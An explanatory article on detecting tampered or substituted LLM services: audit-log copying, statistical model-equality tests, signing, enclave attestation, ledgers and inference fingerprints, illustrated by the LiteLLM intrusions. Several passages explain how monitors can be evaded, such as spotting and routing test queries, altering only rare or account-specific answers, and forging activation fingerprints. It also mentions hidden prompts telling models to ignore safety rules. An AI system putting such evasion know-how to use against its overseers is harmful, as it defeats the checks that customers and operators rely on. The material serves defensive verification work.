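The remedy is to copy each log entry, as soon as the system creates it, to a store that lets the system add entries but not change or delete them. The store also needs its own administrators and logins. If LiteLLM had kept its copies in another repository of the same GitHub organisation, the owner's token would have let the attacker delete those as well.

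GitHub Archive independently keeps such a copy of public activity on GitHub, and Boost Security used it to reconstruct part of the March attack. The archive contained 70 events in which the hijacked account made a private repository public. The changes took 3 minutes and 14 seconds and followed alphabetical order in batches about two seconds apart, which suggests that a script made them. The archive also showed that the same account had closed the warning nine minutes earlier. But it doesn't cover activity inside private repositories or workflow run logs, so companies have to make their own copies of those.

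Scheduled backups are too slow for this purpose. Suppose a system copies its logs every $T$ minutes and an intruder deletes a record $d$ minutes after it appears. The chance that a copy includes the record is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right).$$

The October attacker deleted the release records about 14 minutes after the package appeared. If the records had existed for only those 14 minutes, an hourly copy would have had a 23% chance of capturing them and a daily copy a 1% chance.

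Some software hasn't made it easy to copy logs continuously. In a March 2026 proposal, yuneng-jiang (2026), in *[Feature] Add Audit Log Export to External Callbacks*, explains that LiteLLM stored its audit log only in the gateway's own database and couldn't send it to outside monitoring tools. An intruder with that database's password could have added an administrator and then deleted the entry that recorded it. The proposed export closes this gap for operators who turn it on and send the entries to a separate store.

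An intruder who controls a host can still stop it from sending logs or make it send false ones. Entries that arrived before the intruder took control remain trustworthy, and they often record the break-in. The log store should also raise an alarm when a machine that normally sends entries every few seconds stops sending them.

Operators have to keep logs long enough to cover the whole attack. The malicious release appeared eleven days after the token theft of 10 October, so thirty days of logs would have been enough to investigate the theft. But LiteLLM had exposed its master key on 27 May, so checking whether anyone had used it before October would have required logs going back 147 days from the release. Keeping logs that long creates another risk, because the stored requests and responses may contain keys that still work. The sending system should remove secrets from each log entry before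 the entry leaves the machine.

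## Can a customer test whether the promised model is the one that answers?

The operator of a server can search its logs, but a customer who rents a model sees only the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a dishonest provider without that provider's help. A customer acting alone has to collect answers from the service and test statistically whether the promised model would plausibly have produced them. This test covers the answers but not the billing, which is also part of service integrity.

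Simpler checks, such as looking at one strange reply or asking the model for its name, prove little. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that asking for the name doesn't detect changes in a model's size or version, or quantisation, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits to save memory.

### Comparing two sets of answers

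Suppose the shop rents Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Because Meta publishes the weights, the shop can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The shop's copy has to come from Meta, because if the shop downloaded the same doctored file as the provider, the comparison wouldn't reveal the tampering.

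The shop sends each of its test prompts several times to both the service and the copy, with the same settings. In their main trials, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected 250 answers from each side, an average of ten per prompt. The prompts were short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model continued each one for up to 50 tokens.

The shop then needs a rule for scoring how alike two answers are, which statisticians call a kernel. The one that worked best for Gao and colleagues counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If we treat words as tokens, "Your refund is on its way" and "Your parcel is on its way" match in five of six positions.

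From these scores the shop computes the distance between the two sets of answers, called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)].$$

$P$ is the trusted copy, $Q$ is the service, and $k$ is the kernel. The first term is the average similarity of two answers from the copy, the second is the same average for the service, and the third uses one answer from each. Suppose two answers from the copy match in 30 positions on average, two from the service match in 32, and mixed pairs match in 25. The distance is then $30 + 32 - 2 \times 25 = 12$. If both sides ran the same model, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the distance would be close to 0.

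To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the shop can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and compute the distance again. If it does this 1,000 times and fewer than 50 of these splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level. At this level, the test would falsely flag a faithful service about one time in 20.

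Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it flags a service that differs from the promised model. Median power was 77.4% across a range of quantised and watermarked models, with about ten answers per prompt. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, which few customers would mind. The test nearly always detected an entirely different model, although it detected swaps between closely related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

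In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit. Eleven failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of Meta's weights, though the test does not identify the cause. The answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Together AI passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, as the paper discloses, and the team published its code and data.

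### One answer per prompt

Sending the same question ten times is unusual, so a provider, or an intruder on its servers, could notice it. Zhu and colleagues designed a test in which the customer sends the service 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and has the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times. This moves most of the work to the customer's own machine, which has to generate 10,000 answers.

The trusted copy then scores every answer by how unusual its wording is. At each position, the copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens, so an answer that always uses the most probable token scores 0. If the service's answer to a prompt scores higher than 83 of the copy's 100 answers, its percentile is 0.83.

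If the service runs the promised model, its percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A service with a badly rounded model might choose unusual words more often, which would push the percentiles towards 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures the departure from an even spread:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(r_{(i)} - u_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad u_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest percentile, and $u_i$ is the value it would have if the $n$ percentiles were evenly spaced. The sum grows as the real percentiles move away from these values.

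Zhu and colleagues imitated a provider who cheats only some of the time by sending a share of the requests to an altered model. They varied this share from 0 to 100% and averaged the test's power across those values. A perfect test would score 1, while a useless test, which raises alarms only at its permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, would score 0.05.

The test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 against models quantised to 4 bits. Against 8-bit versions of two models, Gemma and Mistral, it scored 0.049, no better than chance. It did best against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with scores between 0.86 and 0.90. This result is the most relevant to intrusions because an intruder in a gateway can add instructions the same way. However, these prompts changed the model's whole manner. A line that only raised the shop's refund limit would affect far fewer answers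 and be much harder to detect.

A harmless formatting difference can also make the same model look like a different one. When Zhu and colleagues ran the older distance test on Mistral as served by Hugging Face, it raised an alarm every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

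### Replaying the answers on a trusted copy

The two tests above check whether the service's answers have the right statistical pattern. Token-DiFR, a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), checks each token instead. An inference engine gives every possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. A trusted copy of the model with the same seed can therefore work out which token the service should have picked.

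The customer feeds the prompt and the service's finished answer into the trusted copy, which scores every position in a single pass. This takes less computing than writing a new answer. It also stops one early difference from sending the two answers in different directions, because the copy judges each token in light of the words the service had already written. The gap at each position is

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t),$$

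where $\ell_i$ is the copy's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the random number for that token, $T$ is the temperature (the setting for how much randomness to allow), and $t$ is the token the service returned. The gap is 0 if the copy would have picked the same token. If the copy's favourite has a total of 12.4 and the service's token has 12.3, the gap is 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. A gap of 5 is much more suspicious.

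Small gaps also occur on machines that run the model as promised, because computers round their sums and different chips add numbers in different orders. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers even with randomness turned off. In their own trials, more than 98% of tokens matched when the model ran as promised. They cap very large gaps, average over many tokens and compare that average with averages from machines running the promised model.

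They measure how well this separates honest from altered services by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered service gets a higher score than a randomly chosen batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, roughly one long answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

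| Change to the service | AUC with 300 tokens | AUC with 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| The model's short-term memory stored in 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.998 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.702 |

An AUC covers every alarm threshold, including ones that raise too many false alarms to be useful. When Karvonen and colleagues counted only thresholds that falsely flag less than 1% of honest batches, the AUC for 4-bit quantisation at 300 tokens fell from 0.999 to 0.977. It rose to 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

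The customer needs the weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models. The service must also accept the customer's seed and choose tokens with a procedure the customer can copy. vLLM does both, but many providers use their own software. Any customer can avoid these two requirements on the service by setting the temperature to zero, because the engine then always picks the token with the highest score and there are no random numbers to reproduce.

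In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero. Groq and Silicon Flow behaved roughly as advertised, while Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the trusted copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A doctored template that added instructions to every request could have caused a similar difference, so the customer would still have to find the cause.

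### Testing without the weights

Wu and colleagues at Tencent developed Ventor-QTest, which needs only a trusted official service that reports token probabilities, not a local copy of the model. The test uses 12 prompts that ask a model to choose a digit from a short list, sometimes with stated odds. It sends each prompt to the suspect service 50 times and tallies the replies.

The test then compares the share of each reply, $\theta_i$, with the official probability, $\pi_i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

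$$D(\theta \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_i \theta_i \ln\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If the official model picks 3 with probability 60% and 7 with probability 40%, and the suspect service reverses these probabilities, the divergence is $0.4\ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.08$. Wu and colleagues average this over the 12 prompts and subtract the amount expected by chance.

The test covered seven services that offered the same DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's own service scored almost exactly 0. The other six scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all of them, at a cost of about a third of a cent each. DeepInfra, which openly states that it uses 8-bit weights, scored lowest of the six.

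When every reseller fails the test, a failure is weak evidence that an intruder has broken into one of them. The score also didn't predict how well a service worked. The service with the highest score completed 45 of 89 command-line tasks, while DeepSeek's own service completed 48 and another service that had failed the test completed 53.

An average can also hide occasional bad periods, so Ventor-QTest has a second part. The suspect service writes 20 long sequences, and the test measures how far each token departs from the official model's predictions. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services but the second-largest extremes, which suggests that it was usually close to the official model and sometimes far from it. DigitalOcean had the largest extremes and completed only 33 of the 89 tasks, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, so slow servers may explain much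 of the poor result.

### Closed models

Nobody outside the company that developed a closed model can run a trusted copy of it. If the shop buys access through a reseller, it can still use the official service as its reference, because Gao and colleagues' distance test needs only answers. If the shop suspects the official service itself, it can only compare today's answers with its older ones.

The cheapest test uses prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the model's most likely output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these border inputs. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie and visibly change the mix of replies, while an ordinary prompt would still have the same most likely token. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs easily for most of the services they tested, and their method cost a thirtieth as much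 as existing ones.

A drift test can't show that the model was right in the first place. If the shop records its first answers after an intruder has changed the system prompt, the altered behaviour becomes the standard for every later test. Legitimate updates to the provider's models and machines can also set off alarms. The shop should start recording as soon as it begins using a service, and check any alarm against the provider's announcements.

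Drift tests are also useful for open models, because a service that differs from the official weights for a harmless reason may differ by a steady amount. Wu and colleagues tested DigitalOcean four more times and got scores between 0.12 and 0.15, close to the original 0.13. A sudden rise to 0.4 would be a better reason to suspect an intrusion than the original failed test.

### What if an intruder alters only a few answers?

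Researchers validated these tests mostly on cases where a cheaper or altered model answered all requests or a large share of them. A provider has to swap models often to save money, but an intruder who wants a false refund or a back door in a program may need to alter only one answer in 1,000.

Tests that compare whole distributions are poorly suited to detecting such rare changes. If an intruder replaces a small share $p$ of the answers, the reply frequencies shift in proportion to $p$, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. In the example with the digits 3 and 7, the divergence is 0.08 when the service swaps the odds on every request, but about 0.000008 when it swaps them on 1% of requests.

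Detecting so small a difference would take more than two million calls, according to the planning method in Ventor-QTest. With one-token calls, this would cost only about $12. The greater obstacle is that harmless differences between services are thousands of times larger, so the customer couldn't tell the intruder's effect from ordinary variation.

Some newer tests deal with partial changes more directly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents IRIS, which estimates the share of a gateway's traffic that goes to another model and calculates how many queries it needs. IRIS suits cases where a reseller mixes in a cheaper model, but not those where an intruder leaves the model alone and edits an occasional tool call.

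*AgentProv* (2026) applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the tools a model chooses rather than to the text it writes. Two observations count as alike only if they come from the same type of prompt and the model chose the same option. The test could reveal that the shop's assistant has begun to issue refunds where it used to ask a human. It would miss an intruder who raises a refund from 40 to 400 euros, because the model still chooses the same tool.

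### How many answers would the shop have to check?

Checking answers one at a time is a better way to find rare alterations. Suppose an intruder alters a fraction $p$ of requests at random, and the shop can tell with certainty whether any given answer is genuine. Each check misses the intruder with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent checks all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is therefore

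$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the intruder alters 0.1% of requests, 1,000 checks give a 63% chance of catching at least one altered request. A 95% chance takes 2,995 checks, compared with 299 if the intruder alters 1% of requests and 29,956 if the intruder alters 0.01%. In general, a 95% chance takes about $3/p$ checks, where $p$ is the fraction of requests altered.

The same formula shows why a small test is of little use here. The test by Zhu and colleagues uses 100 prompts, so if the intruder alters 0.1% of requests, about 90% of such tests contain no altered answer.

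No real check is perfect. If a check recognises only half of the altered answers, the shop needs to test about 5,990 answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer. False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Among 2,995 answers, the shop can expect only about three altered ones, but a check that wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers will produce about 30 false alarms to investigate.

Token-DiFR comes closest to checking individual answers, because an altered amount in a tool call may produce a large gap at a single token. But honest services occasionally produce large gaps too. In one honest run of Llama 3.1 8B, the trusted copy's settings would have ruled out about 4 in 10,000 tokens. If these occur independently, a genuine 500-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one. A shop that treated each such token as proof of tampering would then wrongly flag over 500 of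 2,995 answers of that length.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault in which the engine ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the model's top choices. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the engine picked between the top two, the average gap failed to reveal the fault. A version that counted only the very largest gaps separated faulty from honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A customer looking for an intruder should therefore examine the largest gaps as well as the average. None of these studies tested the method on a service where an attacker had altered a few tool calls.

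### When the alteration depends on the request

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of alteration. An intruder can easily break this assumption. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the intruder alters the answer to request $x$, and let $D$ be the mix of requests in the shop's test. The chance of catching the intruder is then

$$1-\bigl(1-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[a(x)]\bigr)^n.$$

A test can detect only tampering that affects the requests it sends. Suppose the intruder inflates refunds for one accomplice's account, which sends 0.1% of the shop's requests. If the shop tests from its own account, $a(x)$ is 0 for every test request, so the chance of detection is 0 however many checks it runs.

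The same happens if the alteration depends on what the user asks, as with the templates that needed a trigger phrase and the router that attacked only Rust and Go projects. Adding more test prompts doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger.

An intruder can pass a test by sending its questions to the genuine model, but must first recognise them. Wu and colleagues note that a simple list of known questions is enough to defeat any public test. Keeping the questions secret only delays recognition, because they can leak and an intruder who sees them repeatedly may learn to spot them. Wu and colleagues' own test, which sends the same request for a digit 50 times, would be easy to recognise. They also cite researchers who trained a substitute model to imitate the promised one on a fingerprinting test.

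Testing at temperature zero creates a similar weakness. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the genuine model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. Zhu and colleagues made their test harder to spot by using prompts from real conversations, but they haven't tried it against a provider who knows how it works.

### Checking real answers afterwards

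The shop can avoid most of these problems by checking answers it has already given to customers. It stores each request and response on a machine that the provider and gateway can't reach, then replays a random sample on a trusted copy. The intruder has to decide whether to alter each answer before the shop picks the sample, so they can't tell which answers will be checked. Because the sample comes from real traffic, it can also include the accomplice's requests.

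Replaying a request on a trusted copy of the model requires an open model and a way to reproduce the service's randomness. A shop that runs its assistant at temperature zero already meets the second condition. The trusted copy should receive the request exactly as the shop's application sent it. If a gateway then added hidden instructions, the service's answer may no longer fit the original request, and the replay can reveal the difference.

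The shop can also focus its checks on the requests an intruder would most like to alter. Suppose it handles 100,000 requests, of which 500 lead to large refunds, and an intruder has altered 100 of those 500. A random sample of all requests would need about 2,995 perfect checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If the shop samples only from the large refunds, where one answer in five is false, it needs 14 checks. Because there are only 500 large refunds, the shop could also compare each one with the customer's order, which doesn't require a copy of the model.

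## What do signatures, hardware attestation and proofs of computation establish?

A software publisher or model provider can supply evidence that a customer can't produce alone, such as a signature on a package, a report from a chip or a mathematical proof about one answer. Each kind of evidence proves a narrow claim, and an intruder can often do harm while that claim remains true.

### Hashes and signatures

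Signatures rely on the same kind of hashes used to pin packages. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under SHA-256, a common hash function, so an operator who has the correct hash can detect any change to a download. But an intruder who replaces a package on a website can also replace the hash published next to it.

To sign a file digitally, a publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. The publisher uses the private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. The operator still has to trust that the public key belongs to the publisher, that nobody else has the private key, and that the publisher signs only software it means to release.

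After the attack of March 2026, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with Cosign, an open-source signing tool. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that the aim was to let users verify for themselves that an image came from the company. Dholakia and Jaff had listed the attacks they wanted to guard against: publishing a release with a stolen registry password, altering an image in the registry, or moving a version tag to a different image. A signature check exposes all of these unless the intruder can also sign. But these attacks all take place outside the pipeline that builds and signs the software.

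### The signature on LiteLLM 1.107.0

In October the intruder acted inside LiteLLM's pipeline, which signed the malicious images as it signed every other release. An operator who checked the signature could have confirmed that the image came from that pipeline, but not whether LiteLLM's engineers had intended the release.

A provenance record, a signed statement of the source code and pipeline that produced a package, could have been more useful. The image's build records listed the copycat repository as the source, so a rule that accepted only images built from the real repository would have blocked the release. This check is better left to software, because a person reading the record might have missed the extra hyphen in the repository's name.

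The rule would have worked only because the intruder used an outside repository. The owner's stolen token also gave access to the project's real repository. If the intruder had put the malware there, the provenance record would have listed the right repository and the rule would have accepted the image. But the malicious code would have been in the project's public source, where researchers could have found it more easily.

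Reproducible builds offer another check. A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same bytes. If LiteLLM's builds had been reproducible, someone outside LiteLLM could have built version 1.107.0 from the official source, which was clean, and noticed that the hash didn't match the published package. To make its builds reproducible, a project has to remove every accidental difference between them, such as timestamps. Somebody also has to compare the hashes before customers install the package.

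### What keyless signing fixes

In November, LiteLLM adopted keyless signing, which uses a temporary key that the pipeline doesn't need after the release, so no key has to be stored. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* explains that each release run gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a public signing service. The certificate names the workflow that requested it, and Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature.

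To check an image, the operator specifies the repository, workflow file and branch that should have signed it. LiteLLM advises against using a loose pattern, which might also match a signature from another workflow or branch.

Keyless signing removes the risk that someone copies a permanent key and uses it to sign malware on another machine. The public log also helps a publisher notice misuse. If LiteLLM's maintainers monitored the log for the project's name, they could get an alert about a release nobody had planned, though it might come too late for the first people to install it.

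However, keyless signing wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the intruder could replace the release workflow itself. A malicious workflow with the same file name, on the same branch of the same repository, would get a certificate with the expected identity, which would pass the check LiteLLM recommends.

Operators also need different rules for older images. LiteLLM says to trust signatures from its original key only on images published before version 1.107.0. A signature doesn't prove when it was made, so the operator needs a log entry or another reliable record of the date. Images from 24 October to 15 November have signatures from the replacement key.

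Signing and checking take little computing power, but a signature protects only operators who check it. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the Sigstore Policy Controller can refuse to start images without an accepted signature. It accepts an image that matches any listed signer, so operators should remove keys they no longer need. Google's Binary Authorization can't check LiteLLM's keyless signatures, and Amazon's cloud has no built-in check for Cosign signatures. Operators there can run the check in their own deployment pipeline.

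### Signatures on model weights

A model's publisher can sign its weights in the same way, by hashing every file and signing the list of hashes. The list should also cover the chat template and the default decoding settings, because an intruder can change the model's answers by altering either one.

When a volunteer converts a model to GGUF, the bytes change, so the original publisher's signature is not valid for the new file. The volunteer can sign that file, but the new signature proves only who signed it, not that the template inside matches the original. Checking the template requires comparing it with the original or repeating the conversion.

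A signature is also valid for a model trained on poisoned data if the publisher signed it without noticing the poisoning. The customer of a hosted model also needs to know which file the provider's machine has loaded, and a signature on a file doesn't establish that.

### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. The customer can use attestation to check what is running there. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes attestation in detail.

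When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash, called a measurement, of the program it loads. The customer sends a random number, and the enclave asks the hardware for a report containing the measurement, the random number and the enclave's key for encrypted connections. The hardware signs the report with a key that the customer can trace back to the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value and only then sends private data, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.

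The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report, and including the connection key stops them from passing on a genuine report from a protected machine while directing the customer's data to an unprotected one.

A successful check proves that a genuine enclave loaded a particular program and that the customer's connection ends inside it, but not that the program is safe. If someone had loaded LiteLLM 1.107.0 into an enclave, the hardware would have produced a valid report. The customer therefore has to get the expected measurement from someone who has inspected the source code and built the program from it.

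The measurement also describes the program as it started, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the protected program small.

Attesting a whole model service requires measuring the weights, template and settings as well as the inference engine. If the attestation report covers only the engine, such as vLLM, it proves that the right engine is running, but that engine could be running the wrong model. The accelerators also have to support protected execution. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% for this on NVIDIA's H100 processor. It adds that only some NVIDIA processors support protected execution, so providers that use other chips would have to redesign their systems.

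### A gateway that its operator can't read

A gateway needs much less computing power than a model, which makes it easier to protect. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a gateway that handles the text of requests and answers inside an enclave. The ordinary host outside the enclave, which is assumed to be hostile, still handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account.

Suppose the shop's assistant sends a refund request through AEGIS. A small program on the shop's machine checks the enclave's report and doesn't release the customer's message until the check succeeds. According to the paper, earlier attested gateways checked only after the customer had sent the message. The enclave then queries the host for the account to use. The host can choose a provider from a fixed list but can't supply a network address, so it can't redirect the message to a stranger's server. The enclave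 opens its own encrypted connection to the provider and passes the answer back unchanged.

An intruder who controls the host now sees only encrypted text and can't raise a refund from 40 to 400 euros. In the paper's tests, four kinds of attack worked on an ordinary gateway but failed against AEGIS: rewriting a tool call, substituting a package with a misspelt name, attacking only after a trigger, and copying secrets. AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request, which is negligible when the model takes seconds to answer.

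The part of AEGIS that handles this text is 851 lines long, and customers can rebuild it from source to confirm the measurement. To test whether customers could also inspect it with AI tools, the researchers planted ten violations of its security rules in the code. One coding agent found eight and another found all ten. This was a small pilot, and an agent that finds planted faults may still miss accidental ones.

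AEGIS can stay this small because it doesn't translate requests between providers' formats. An organization that uses LiteLLM for that would have to do the translation elsewhere. The host can still see each message's length, timing and recipient, and it can refuse to forward a message. The design assumes the model provider is honest, so it offers no protection if the provider's own host is compromised.

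### Physical attacks on the hardware

The AEGIS design also does not cover attacks by people who can physically tamper with the machine. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which all used a device placed between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50. TEE.fail needed less than $1,000 of equipment and worked on the DDR5 memory in newer servers.

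WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the fact that these processors always produce the same encrypted text when they store the same value at the same address. By watching for repetitions, the researchers could work out secrets, including keys that Intel processors use for attestation. Someone with such a key can forge a report for a program that isn't running in an enclave. TEE.fail also showed that this undermined attestation for NVIDIA's protected GPUs.

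Intel and AMD replied that these protections aren't meant to prevent physical attacks. That is reasonable for a provider worried about network intruders, who can't attach a device to its memory. It is less reassuring for a customer who wants protection from the provider or its data-centre staff. That customer has to trust whoever has physical access to the machine, and a valid attestation report doesn't show who that is.

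### Tamper-evident ledgers

Rekor, the log that records LiteLLM's signatures, is a tamper-evident ledger. Anyone who keeps a short summary of it can later detect changes to its older entries.

The ledger usually relies on a Merkle tree. The program hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. The ledger's operator can prove that an entry belongs to a tree with a million entries by supplying only about 20 other hashes, because $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. A similar proof shows that today's ledger extends yesterday's without altering it. Readers also have to compare their roots, because a dishonest operator could show different people different versions of the ledger.

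A model provider could keep a ledger of the hashes of the weights, template and settings that make up each model version. The shop could then check whether the provider had announced a change on the day the answers began to differ. The entry would show what the provider claimed to be running, though a hijacked host could be running something else.

A ledger of answers could expose a gateway that alters them. Suppose the provider publishes, for each answer $m$, the value

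$$c = \mathrm{Hash}(m \,\|\, r),$$

where $r$ is a random number joined to the answer. The random number stops outsiders from guessing short answers and checking their hashes. The provider sends $r$ to the shop, which computes the same hash from the answer it received. If a gateway has changed 40 to 400 on the way, the hashes won't match. The shop has to fetch the ledger directly, as otherwise the gateway could alter that too. An intruder on the provider's host could still change the answer before the provider hashes it, and the ledger would then faithfully preserve a false answer.

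### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Other methods produce evidence about the computation behind an answer. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A different model, or a more coarsely rounded copy of the same model, produces different activations even when it outputs the same words.

TOPLOC, a method published in 2025, makes a compact fingerprint from the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. The provider sends this fingerprint with the answer. A verifier then runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and checks that the activations match the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verifier needs the weights and a powerful GPU, so a customer of a closed model can't run this check.

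The fingerprint shows that the answer is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder could write any answer, run it through the genuine model afterwards and send the resulting fingerprint. This extra step is quick, because a model typically processes finished text three to ten times as fast as it writes new text. Checking whether the model would have picked each word, as Token-DiFR does, prevents much of this cheating.

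Karvonen and colleagues also developed their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. According to Rinberg and colleagues, it detects 4-bit rounding from as few as two tokens, while Token-DiFR needs about 300. It is therefore good at catching a cheaper version of the model, but a matching fingerprint doesn't prove where the words came from.

It also matters when the provider produces a fingerprint. If a verifier asks for one only after receiving an answer, a dishonest provider can use a cheaper model for ordinary customers and the genuine model for the verifier. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) proposes that the provider commit to a fingerprint with every answer. The provider uses a small network to break the model's internal state into recognisable features, and records which ones are active at each position. It sends the root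 of a Merkle tree of these records with the answer. The verifier then picks positions at random, and the provider has to reveal the records it committed to for those positions.

Liu tested the method on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and it rejected all 17 simulated attackers. The overhead was 18.5% when the server handled one request at a time and at most 2.1% when it handled 32 together. The threshold for one model was the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could trigger a false alarm. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.6%.

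A provider could evade the check by serving answers from a cheap model while running the genuine one just to produce the records. In Liu's test this cost 97% as much as honest service, so a provider would save almost nothing. But the cost wouldn't deter an intruder who is using someone else's hardware and doesn't pay to run it. Liu suggests adding hardware attestation to close this gap.

### Checking without a copy of the model

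TensorCommitments lets the verifier work without a GPU. The provider fits a polynomial to the activations from a run and sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the polynomial without revealing it. The verifier then asks for the polynomial's value at chosen points and a proof that each value is correct.

The proof uses a fact from school algebra. If $f(a) = y$, then $f(X) - y$ is divisible by $X - a$. For example, if $f(X) = X^2 + 1$, then $f(2) = 5$, and

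$$f(X) - 5 = X^2 - 4 = (X-2)(X+2).$$

The provider can show the factor $X+2$ as evidence. If the provider falsely claimed that $f(2)$ was 6, it would have to divide $X^2 - 5$ by $X - 2$, which leaves a remainder. TensorCommitments performs this check in encrypted form and uses polynomials in several variables, which suit the grid-like layout of a model's data.

With Meta's LLaMA 2, the method added 0.97% to the provider's computing time, and verification took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. However, whoever sets up the system must use a secret number and then destroy that number, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. The verifier also checks only selected layers, so an intruder might escape detection by altering others. Baser and colleagues state that the commitments alone don't establish where the data came from.

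### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can establish that an entire computation was correct without revealing the data it used. A provider could use one to prove that an answer came from the model it had committed to, while keeping the weights secret. The customer would have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the provider's machine.

The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. In 2024, zkLLM reported producing such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. More recently, Rinberg and colleagues put the time for models like LLaMA 2 at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. If every token took 15 minutes, a 300-token answer would take 75 hours. Existing systems also have to do the model's arithmetic in whole numbers, which Guo and colleagues describe as inefficient on modern GPUs. A customer waiting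 for a refund would not accept such a delay, so these proofs are useful mainly for checking a few answers afterwards.

### Random audits

IMMACULATE takes this approach. The provider commits to the full-precision model in advance, and with each answer it also commits to the scores the model gave the possible tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like a normal customer's and asks for a proof about an answer only after receiving it.

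The provider has to prove how far its scores are from the full-precision model's. The scores don't have to match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. If the full-precision model gives "refund" a 60% chance and the service gives it 61%, rounding could explain the gap, but it couldn't if the service gave it 90%. Over many audits, a cheaper model produces consistently larger gaps, while coarser rounding makes the gaps more varied.

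IMMACULATE can also expose overbilling. Many services charge for hidden reasoning tokens, and a customer can't tell from the answer how many there were. The method requires the provider to account for every step it charges for, so invented tokens show up as steps that don't fit the model.

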